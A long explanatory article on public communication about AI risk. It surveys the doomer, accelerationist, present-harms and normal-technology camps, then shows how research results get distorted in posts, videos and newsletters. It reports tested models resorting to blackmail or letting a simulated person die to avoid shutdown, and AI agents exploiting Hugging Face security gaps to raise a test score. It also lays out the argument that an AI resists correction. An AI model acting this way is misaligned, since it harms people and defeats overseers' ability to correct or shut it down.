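# Public communication about AI risk on social media, and how audiences judge competing sources

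## The camps, the channels and the terms

Public communication about AI risk includes the posts, videos, newsletters, open letters and interviews from which most people learn what advanced artificial intelligence might do to them. Researchers study how claims about AI spread and how audiences choose between sources that contradict one another. That choice is hard because few readers can check claims about the most capable systems, which companies build in private, and because many prominent speakers work for those companies, invest in them, campaign against them or earn a living by commenting on them.

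Much of the argument concerns existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Not everyone uses the term this way. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reserve it for extinction, while Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that some critics also apply "existential" to threats to particular people or communities. So two people can agree that AI poses an existential risk but have different events in mind.

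### Four positions

Safety advocates warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want governments and companies to slow it, regulate it or make it safe first. Some worry mainly about misuse, for instance a small group that builds a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. The better-known fear is of a system that escapes control, and Swoboda and colleagues lay out the reasoning behind it in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a goal its makers didn't intend. Whatever the goal, staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the goal unchanged will help the system achieve it. A system able to improve its own design might do so repeatedly and quickly surpass human ability. When its makers notice the mismatch and try to correct it, the system resists, and it plans and persuades better than they do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal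 Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, forecasts the self-improvement step within two to ten years.

Safety advocates fault other people's communication for complacency. Futrelle (2026) makes the charge in his title, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Bristow and colleagues record a related complaint that critics dismiss the idea of uncontrollable AI with words such as "fearmongering" and never argue against it.

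Opponents call safety advocates "doomers". The word was already internet slang for people resigned to collapse, and in the AI debate it became linked to "p(doom)", a half-joking term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. *Doomer vs Accelerationist* (Waite, 2023) describes a doomer as someone with a high p(doom). Some people accept the name, including Emmett Shear, who called himself a doomer in August 2023 and ran OpenAI for a few days that November.

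Accelerationists believe that faster AI development does more good than harm and that warnings about its risks are the greater danger. Their simplest argument is that if AI can cure diseases and end scarcity, anyone who delays it is responsible for the people who die in the meantime. A column in Prospect quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who accused those worried about "tech ethics" and "risk management" of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering.

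Some accelerationists use the label e/acc, short for effective accelerationism. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with the resources available and that many safety advocates come from. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces the label to posts on Twitter, now X, of 31 May and 1 June 2022. In one of them, a founder joked that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys". The best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos. He had about 67,000 followers when Forbes revealed his identity, according to Studio Dirt.

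Beff's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from physics. He reasons that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, that life and intelligence came out of this tendency, and that markets continue it by directing resources to whoever finds a use for them. He argues that regulators work from crude models of a system they can only partly observe, and that their rules mostly suppress the variety from which improvement comes. He therefore prefers to let the market find the uses of a new technology, which he considers "much better than fear-mongering". The argument is weakest where it moves from how the universe tends to behave to what people ought to want. A reader objected under the post that, by the same logic, a doctor could leave a cancer untreated so that the patient's nutrients return to the soil. Beff also calls himself a post-humanist, with no special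 loyalty to biological life. Waite describes post-humanists as much the rarer wing of the movement, and most of its appeal lies elsewhere. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* presents accelerationism as an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

Present-harms critics hold that bias, labour, privacy and similar harms deserve the attention that talk of extinction gets. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) lists some of these harms: floods of machine-made text, the theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres, lost jobs, and the power one industry gains from a general infatuation with AI. Bristow and colleagues say the critics and safety advocates disagree partly because their values differ. The critics, they say, give priority to people who are already the most burdened, while safety advocates tend to favour the greatest number of people,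 including future generations.

The critics' main charge is distraction. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in the Prospect article that regulating around "a future fantasy" means losing sight of where the real power lies. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru went further in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. She called the companies' position "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning that they hope to shape the rules that will bind them.

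Swoboda and colleagues wrote the distraction argument out as premises and found its causal claims poorly supported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry more simply, and extra investment need not take anything away from work on present harms. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and so has a stake in the answer, though readers can check the logic for themselves.

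Holders of the normal-technology view expect AI to spread, and institutions to manage it, much as happened with electricity and the internet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They offer it as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations adopting those products. Laboratories may invent methods quickly, but habits, laws and institutions slow the later stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, giving people many chances to steer the technology.

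They dislike the hype in the other camps. They criticise both utopians and dystopians for treating AI as something close to a separate species, and they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes people in charge of AI strategy in various industries who had started to doubt their own sensible approach "because of all the hype". It also explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or harmless, which is a common misreading, and cites AI companions and "AI psychosis" as effects that surprised most observers.

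### Why two camps are too few

Journalists tend to present these positions as opposing pairs, either doomers against accelerationists or "AI safety" against "AI ethics". Bristow and colleagues argued against the second pairing. That pairing drew wide notice in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted AI companies restrained but thought the letter gave priority to speculative dangers over existing harms.

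The two stereotypes do correspond to a real disagreement, over how likely it is that people will lose control of an AI system. Many other questions cut across it. Will machines soon do most economically useful work? Is the concentration of power in AI companies undemocratic? Does the open release of powerful models add to the danger? A person's answer to one of these does not fix the answer to the next, and people on both the political left and the right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. Both supposed camps support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues argue from examples and did not count how many people hold which combination; they knew of no attempt to map the whole field. (UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, partly supported one of them.)

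The mixing is clearer in individuals. Shear, the self-described doomer, added in the same post that he was "basically e/acc" on everything except attempts to build human-level general AI. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator on X (not the Narayanan who co-wrote the normal-technology essay), once had e/acc in his profile but later decided that the movement was not for him. *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, by the safety advocate Liron Shapira, recounts a debate between the two in which Narayanan said he expected AI to start improving itself within a year, a forecast many doomers would find aggressive, yet put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that many AI systems will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this will stop any one of them from taking control of the future.

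Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, takes the opposite technical view, that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but still thinks pursuing it is dangerous. Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he said one insider's warning in September 2026 exaggerated what AI would do soon but was plausible and disturbing.

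Opposed camps can also agree on more than their audiences suppose. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes rapid progress towards superintelligence. Both groups agree that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, that AI should not run critical systems, and that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models. They still disagree sharply about the longer term. A few weeks earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that blending the two outlooks risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", since each rests on its own account of how technology changes society. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) likewise treats "is AI normal?" as the question underlying the dispute between boosters and doomers.

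Some critics would merge some of the camps. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's old impulses. The 2026 Prospect article makes a similar point about boosters and doomers, who both proclaim how powerful the technology is.

### The channels, 2022 to 2026

Each channel favours a different kind of message. Specialist forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where safety advocates argued for years before the public took notice, suit long posts and long replies. Newsletters, many of them on the platform Substack, deliver essays to subscribers. X suits short claims that other users can repost quickly. YouTube carries long interviews and brief explainers. TikTok's algorithm picks short videos for each viewer, while Reddit groups posts by topic and ranks them largely by users' votes.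 The same work often appears in several places. Shapira, for example, put his two-hour debate on YouTube and the transcript on Substack.

In 2022 the audience was small. Early e/acc supporters met in live audio rooms on Twitter, and the 2022 posts that Know Your Meme singles out as popular drew around 200 likes each. ChatGPT's release that November and the open letter of March 2023 brought in newspapers and politicians. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, the youth-culture magazine Dazed was explaining "doomer" and "e/acc" to its readers. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both came out in April 2025, and their authors say they found far more readers than expected. By September 2026 a resigning researcher's post on X could set off calls for action in Congress. Later that autumn Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang,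 posted that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a congresswoman who demanded on X that Congress pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

### Four terms for describing messages

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects of it and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) coordinated to exploit security gaps at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test. A cautionary post might read, "Hundreds of AI agents joined forces and attacked a real company." An optimistic one might read, "The agents were chasing a test score, and engineers have learned which gaps to close." The first post presents the event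 as a loss of control that calls for restraint, while the second presents it as an engineering fault that calls for better testing.

A *curated account* is an account or newsletter that mainly selects, condenses and comments on other people's material. Prakash Narayanan runs one on X, @8teAPi, where he reacts to AI news from an optimistic standpoint for nearly 60,000 followers. The people who run these accounts influence readers by choosing what to pass on, even when every item is accurate.

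*Engagement* means measured reactions to a post, such as views, likes, replies and reposts. A view does not indicate agreement, and the number of views is not the number of people, since someone who scrolls past a post twice may be counted twice. Know Your Meme reproduces a March 2023 post by the musician Grimes about acceleration that had 763,300 views and 4,206 likes, or about one like for every 180 views.

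*Salience* is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, which is separate from their opinion on it. For example, a voter may be convinced that AI could end in disaster and still choose a candidate based on housing prices.

### True, honest, competent

Readers often treat three questions about a warning or a reassurance as one: whether the claim is true, whether its source is honest, and whether the source is competent to judge it. For example, they might not separate these questions when a researcher at an AI company puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent.

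Whether he is honest depends on whether he believes the figure and has told his audience what he stands to gain from it. Some critics suspect that alarm benefits his employer. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) summarises their theory that fear excites investors and brings in regulation so costly that new competitors cannot enter. Big Technology's article argues the opposite, because calls for a pause threaten companies that need fast growth to justify their valuations. It grants that a whistleblower may win book deals and jobs, but adds that this does not invalidate the warning. Because these incentives conflict, anyone who argues from motive needs to specify whose motive they mean.

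Competence depends on knowledge of a particular field, not just on intelligence or seniority. A person can know a great deal about training language models and very little about epidemics or military command. According to Talking Points Memo, Marcus thinks most insiders who predict extinction lack knowledge of the fields they expect it to come from. The linguist Emily Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. In the Prospect article, she asks for "many different kinds of expertise", whereas reporters have mostly turned to people in the industry.

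No one has an empirical method for calculating the probability that a system which does not yet exist will kill everyone, and Big Technology's article calls such percentages guesswork. Neither a speaker's motives nor their knowledge can establish whether a guess is right. If readers can test a claim directly, for example by running a published program, the speaker's character hardly matters. They can't test extinction forecasts this way, so they judge the speaker instead, and then mistake what they learn about the speaker's motives for evidence about AI.

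Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the chief executives' warnings may be self-serving but still hold that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* (2026), an opinion piece in The Indian Express, takes a similar approach to policy. It argues that warnings from people with commercial interests in the rules should inform public decisions without determining them, and that a government that rejects the extinction forecast can still require that someone is able to switch a system off.

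## How research findings are summarised in posts, videos and curated accounts

Most people who read a post about AI risk have not read the research behind it. They see a summary, often of another summary, and the claim can change substantially even when everyone who passes it on is honest. Four details are especially easy to lose: the test conditions, how often the result occurred, whether the researchers steered the system towards it, and their caveats.

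### From paper to meme

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a safety report describing a fictional test in which the model often turned to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. A month later Anthropic's researchers published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a larger study of sixteen models from several companies. They gave each model a job at an invented company, a reason to expect that someone would replace it, and information it could use against that person. The highest rate of blackmail was 96 per cent. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers said leading models would normally refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic stressed it had set up the tests to limit the models' choices. The researchers also said they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

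A long paper has room to explain the conditions behind a result. A press release has less room, and its writers want coverage, so the striking number tends to go at the top and the conditions further down. A headline is even shorter. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, stated directly under the headline that the test was fictional, but a person who saw only the headline in a feed would not have learned that the engineer and the affair were invented.

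Summaries often also leave out how frequently a behaviour occurred. Anthropic tested sixteen models and found widely differing rates of blackmail, but eWeek's title, *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, turns those rates into a general rule with the words "all" and "will". Improve the News' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Found to Blackmail Developers in Tests* keeps the condition by ending with "in Tests". But the same site, which presents news as opposing "narratives", also wrote that the system resorts to blackmail "84% of the time to avoid being shut down". That figure comes from one scenario that researchers wrote for the test, and it doesn't show how often the model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

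On X, writers often split a summary into a thread of linked posts. The first post usually gives the main number, but the caveat may be in a later one, and a user who reposts only the first then shares the number without the caveat.

Whether the researchers steered the system is harder to convey, and both camps have simplified it. In the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, the director asks whether anybody taught the model to blackmail people, and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI could evade human control, answers that it learned to do so on its own. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, calls this misleading because Anthropic's researchers pressured the model strongly and went through hundreds of prompts before they got the result. Ladish is right that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but "on its own" leaves out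 the researchers' work to make blackmail the obvious way out. Weiss-Blatt overstates their role when she writes that they ensured blackmail would be the default, since some models chose it far less often than others. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers later blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, which would mean that the model did learn the behaviour, from what people had written about AI.

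A meme has room for little more than a paper's claim. It often doesn't link to the paper either, so readers have no direct way to look up the conditions under which the claim holds.

Exaggeration can also start in the press release, before any journalist or video maker gets involved. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities, all issued in 2011, with the papers they announced and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than the matching statement in the paper. Forty per cent of the releases contained exaggerated advice to readers, and 33 per cent contained exaggerated claims about cause and effect, such as that a food prevents a disease when the paper reported only a correlation. Among releases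 about animal research, 36 per cent overstated what the results meant for humans.

When a press release exaggerated cause and effect, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when the release had kept to the paper. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, and it covered health research in 2011, so its findings may not apply to AI research today. Still, the results make it harder to put all the blame on reporters. Sumner and colleagues also found no evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

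### "Blackmail" becomes "murder"

Drew Spartz makes videos about AI safety for his YouTube channel, Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. His video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is Spartz's own account, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports from an event for content creators.

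In the paper, Anthropic's researchers describe another scenario, in which a person was in mortal danger and the model could stop help from arriving. Most of the models did so in at least some runs. The researchers called this set-up even more contrived than the blackmail one and used it to look for the limits of what the models would do.

Spartz was describing a real result. In the simulation, models chose an action that would have killed someone if the situation had been real. But "murder" ordinarily means that somebody is dead, and the simulation involved no real person. Using the new word also made a side experiment, the least realistic test in the paper, represent the whole study. The video can explain all this to viewers, but many more people will have scrolled past the title without watching.

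The view count is weak evidence of the word's effect. Spartz changed the title of a video that was already online and had no unchanged copy to compare it with, and YouTube's recommendation system may have promoted the video for other reasons. If he is right, a video maker has a stronger reason to exaggerate than the British press officers, who gained no measurable coverage from exaggerating. Spartz has since moved towards narrative videos, some of which imagine how superhuman AI could take over the world. These videos aren't based on experiments, so they can't misreport one, but viewers also have less to check.

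### A score without its test condition

Summaries of good news about AI also leave out its conditions. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Definitions of AGI vary, but most refer to a system about as capable as people across a wide range of work. A score of 99.9 per cent on a test called ARC-AGI-3 seemed to support Brockman.

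In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, an AI system plays an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

A harness is the software around a model, which controls, among other things, what information the model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on its earlier work. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when ARC Prize set its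 reasoning effort to "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness at any setting. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because only that harness tests all the models under the same conditions.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent score in its opening text and the test condition in a footnote. According to the footnote, OpenAI used its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". The footnote does not give the lower score. A results table lists the 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

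That pair of numbers spread widely, although the 7.8 per cent came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) printed both without saying so. The article warned that the figures came from OpenAI and that nobody had independently reproduced them at launch. For this test the warning was wrong, since ARC Prize had run Astra itself and published both scores on launch day. The outlet later acknowledged the omission in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gave the like-for-like comparison as 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent and called that "an enormous jump" as well.

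The Rundown AI, an enthusiastic newsletter, put the 99.9 per cent figure first in its list of details about the launch. Just above that list, it suggested that the early benchmarks "may already be making the case" for Brockman. ARC Prize, however, says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world, so it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Even people close to the test described its results incompletely or inconsistently. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". ARC Prize measured this with the Provider Adapter, which the quotation doesn't mention. François Chollet, who reviewed ARC Prize's write-up, gave the Standard score as 66 per cent in a post, but the published table lists it as 62.7 per cent.

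Other writers kept the condition, which took about a sentence. Willison, who runs a weblog of links and comments on AI, reported both scores, the cost of each run and what the adapter does. Buntz (2026) put both results in a launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* said the higher score needs its caveat whenever it is quoted, and compared the adapter to a person remembering what they had just tried.

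OpenAI made its case for the higher number in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch. The company argued that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. The argument is reasonable for testing a model that people will use with its memory switched on, but it also undermines the table in the September announcement. If the two settings tripled Sol's scores, 7.8 per cent is too low a figure to compare with Astra's 99.9.

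Sceptics also made errors. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributed Astra's record scores to "heavy prompt optimization", but ARC Prize explains the gap differently. The Next Web's second headline overstated its case by claiming that the number came from a harness and not the model. The same model scored 62.7 per cent without the adapter, about eight times its predecessor's score.

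Even someone who copied a figure carefully could end up with a wrong one, because some of the original figures changed. The Next Web reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived versions of OpenAI's announcement and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's published hallucination rate, how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. Some of the changes favoured OpenAI's competitors, and an employee of one AI company told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch.

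### Summaries written by language models

People who once relied on a journalist or a newsletter for a summary can now ask a chatbot. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten language models summarise scientific and medical texts, then checked whether each of the 4,900 summaries drew a broader conclusion than its source. A model overgeneralises, for example, if it writes that a treatment helps patients when the researchers wrote only that it helped the patients in their trial.

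Most of the language models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested overgeneralised research findings when summarising them, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The worst performers, including DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and asking a model to avoid inaccuracies made the problem more common. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries as in summaries that human experts had written for a medical readership.

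The specialists who wrote the human summaries were writing for doctors and are probably more careful than the average person posting on X, so the study doesn't show that chatbots distort research more than social media users do. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted a change from past to present tense as a generalisation, though some readers would call it ordinary summary style. Companies have since replaced the models tested. Still, eWeek's headline about blackmail contains the same error that Peters and Chin-Yee measured, and a language model can now add it at any step between the paper and the meme.

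### What curated accounts select

The person who runs a curated account also decides what to leave out, and readers don't know how many other examples there were. When a safety advocate gathered twenty screenshots of hostile tweets about the field to show that it had an image problem, one reader replied that anyone could find equally hostile tweets about Mother Teresa.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher whose criticism of *The AI Doc* appears above, writes a sceptical newsletter called AI Panic. Most of the thirteen posts she lists on her website concern the money, organisations and tactics of safety advocates, with titles such as "Panic-as-a-Business is Expanding". These are legitimate subjects, but a person who read nothing else would learn much more about who funds the warnings than about the research they draw on.

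She also selects from the findings within a single study. Her post "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", listed in the newsletter directory Reletter, summarises a study titled *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* The study's title is about which harms move people, but her headline reports only the one that does not. A cautionary account could have reported the harms that do mobilise people from the same study and been just as accurate.

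Weiss-Blatt also leaves out conditions, although she objected to the documentary because it left out how the blackmail test worked. In her review, she quotes the safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky as having written that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". By the end, she shortens this to "bombing data centers". The word "rogue" limited the proposal to data centres that break the rules, and without it Yudkowsky appears to want to bomb any data centre.

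Some curators summarise other curators' posts. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* condenses two posts by another curator, which it describes as "quite long", into a few lines. The summary attributes the argument to her, and a disclaimer says that it follows her point of view and may also reflect the newsletter's own biases. Few curated accounts are so open about this. But the headline, which people are more likely to see, states her claim as a fact.

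Enthusiast newsletters choose which subjects to cover and how prominently to place them. The Rundown AI ran the Astra launch as its top story, above a tip for getting better results from ChatGPT and an item on sharper weather forecasts from Google. Readers of such newsletters mostly see AI news about new products and record scores. Even if each item is correct, as the 99.9 per cent figure was, together they suggest that the only news about AI is progress.

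### The dispute over Kat Woods's posts

Kat Woods, a co-founder of the AI safety organisation Nonlinear, does something similar for the cautionary side. She posts several times a day on Reddit forums about AI, futurology and effective altruism, often sharing the same item in several. She appears to make some memes herself, but most of what she posts comes from other people, including screenshots of tweets, articles with catchy titles, videos, and jokes about philosophy or productivity. She favours images and videos that readers can take in without leaving the page.

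In 2025 Woods's posts set off a long argument among people who mostly share her worries about AI. The critic who started it agreed with the facts behind many of her memes but objected to how she presented them. The critic thought the posts tried to provoke emotion and did little to help readers understand the subject. One meme, for example, implied that every objection to existential risk has an easy answer and that only a fool would doubt the risk, though people who have studied the question for years find it hard. The critic feared that newcomers would associate AI safety with bad jokes and stop taking it seriously.

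People also complained that Woods had uploaded a small creator's video directly to Reddit without linking to the original, which probably reduced the creator's viewership. They also objected that she posted the same things everywhere, so once-distinct forums had begun to look alike and regular readers saw fewer different opinions about AI.

Woods's defenders replied that nobody should judge a meme as an essay. A forum for careful argument can require its members to explain and never persuade, but the rest of the internet has no such rule, and the people Woods reaches there may never open a long post. Some thought the average visitor to those forums would think a little better about AI after seeing her memes. The critic had compared her posts to the campaigns of PETA, the animal rights group, which many people find embarrassing. A commenter with a background in animal activism answered that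 PETA has changed what people consider acceptable even while annoying them, and that more moderate groups get the credit. If the same holds for AI, an unpopular messenger can still change people's opinions.

The two sides partly had different audiences in mind. The critic admitted to not being the intended reader, and a joke that irritates someone who has followed AI safety for years may be the first thing a newcomer hears about the subject. Content can also reach more beginners while losing credibility with experts, so both sides could be right about the audience they were considering.

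Neither had much evidence. One commenter spent about five minutes looking through Woods's posts and found that most scored at least as well as usual for their forum, with replies that were often sceptical but rarely scornful. Another had noticed that r/singularity, a forum long friendly to fast AI progress, had become more worried about safety over six months. Woods might have contributed to that, but so might AI news in the same period. The critic also pointed out that the votes could be skewed, because people who dislike the posts may leave and only those who enjoy them remain to vote. Nobody in the argument had measured what readers, including those who left, believed before and after seeing the posts, which would be needed to answer the question.

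## What large-scale studies of posts show

Nobody in the argument over Kat Woods's memes knew how typical they were of what people post about AI. To study such questions, researchers download thousands or millions of posts and sort them with a program. This method can show which subjects people write about and how the mix changes over the years. It is much worse at showing which side people take, because a program that can identify a post's subject often can't distinguish fear from joking or quoting somebody else.

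### How a topic model sorts a million tweets

The broadest of these studies covers AI as a whole, and risk is a small part of it. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 371,312 English-language newspaper articles, about 1.4 million tweets and 57 interviews with people who work in AI. The articles run from January 2018 to June 2024. The tweets stop on 20 April 2023, the latest date available before Twitter closed the service used to download them. The study included any text with a term from a long list, which has "artificial intelligence" and "large language model" but also "robot", "big data" and "self-driving car", and one of the topics it found on Twitter was robot vacuum cleaners.

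A topic model is a program that finds groups of related words without anyone telling it which subjects to look for. Older models treat a document as a bag of words and ignore their order. Anthis and colleagues used a newer method called discourse atoms. It starts by giving every word a vector, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that works like a set of map coordinates. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar coordinates, so "chatbot" should end up near "virtual assistant" and far from "missile". A second program then looks for a limited number of new points on the same map, the atoms, chosen so that a few of them, added together in the right proportions, come close to the position of any given word:

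word ≈ c₁ × atom₁ + c₂ × atom₂ + … + cₖ × atomₖ

For any one word, almost all the c's are zero. "Chip", for example, might consist mostly of an atom for computer hardware, with a little of an atom for medical implants. The researchers name each atom after reading the words closest to it. Topics from older models usually stop making sense beyond 10 or 20, while this method can produce 100 or 200 that people can interpret.

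The atoms' names are easy to misread. On Twitter, the words closest to the "Existential Risk" atom are "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Both people who warn that AI will wipe out humanity and people who mock the warning use these words. In the newspapers, the words near the "Acceleration" atom include "accelerated", "brave new" and "postpandemic", which have little to do with accelerationists. The nearest words to another atom, "X-risk Campaigns", include "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", so it probably mixes talk of extinction with the separate campaign against killer robots. They also include "originally appeared", a phrase from the credit lines of republished articles.

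Adding up these topics therefore can't show which camp is winning, and Anthis and colleagues don't use them that way. They describe the atoms as building blocks that people combine for their own purposes. An entrepreneur might combine the topic of computer chips with talk of a new industrial revolution, while a critic might pair it with fear of uncontrolled AI. Their comparison of the two sources is modest. Newspapers wrote relatively more about the parts of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, and Twitter users wrote relatively more about social issues, such as European law.

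### Slowing down and speeding up

Anthis and colleagues relied mainly on the interviews to determine people's positions. They interviewed 30 people in 2021 and 27 in 2023, including 13 who took part both times, and asked about topics identified using early versions of the model. All the interviewees had attended AI events advertised on LinkedIn. About three-quarters were men, and half lived in the United States. The researchers identified three debates from the interviews and texts combined.

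The debate about method is over whether to build AI top-down, with rules written by human experts, or bottom-up, by having it learn from data, as today's language models do. Supporters of the bottom-up approach talk about abilities that emerge as systems grow. Critics point to bias in the data and, in some cases, existential risk from future systems. One data scientist complained that her colleagues only wanted to "predict, predict, predict" and no longer cared about cause and effect.

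People in the debate about mind disagree over whether an AI system is a tool, something like a coworker, or something in between. One interviewee called the word "coworker" a marketing ploy. Another was willing to call the systems "an early proto-entity". A researcher at a leading laboratory thought they probably had no overarching goal. If that stays true of more advanced systems, one step in the safety advocates' argument about loss of control fails.

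The third debate, about morality, is closest to the dispute between safety advocates and accelerationists. Interviewees who focused on harms wanted caution, regulation or a slower pace, while those who focused on benefits wanted development to continue or speed up. Few mixed the two. Some people supported speed without making a moral argument for it. They considered the ethical questions settled or thought they were not engineers' business. A software engineer said he switches off completely when he hears "catastrophic" or any other "big sounding" word.

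The people who wanted caution mostly talked about racial bias, the environment and the power of large technology companies. An Indian data scientist compared AI to the British textile trade, which bought cheap Indian cotton, sold the finished cloth back to India and ruined the local industry. Many people on the "slow down" side were therefore closer to critics of AI's present harms than to safety advocates, and a count of posts for and against slowing down would group the two together. Anthis and colleagues don't report how many posts or interviewees took each side, and they warn that their sample is not representative.

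The researchers suggest one way a warning can have the opposite of its intended effect. A safety advocate might write that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly. As people repeat the message, they drop the second half, and investors take "superintelligence is coming" as a reason to hurry. The researchers' best-known example is a 2023 tweet in which Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is a single remark, and Altman had reasons to tease Yudkowsky, who is his critic. The researchers did not measure any effect of frames on AI development and present the idea only as plausible.

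### Which risks people write about

Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme in a 2024 article in Nature Human Behaviour. Their four narratives are existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Based on the summary in the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), the first three correspond fairly well to safety advocates, accelerationists and present-harms critics. The normal-technology view has no narrative of its own, perhaps because the essay that named it appeared six months later.

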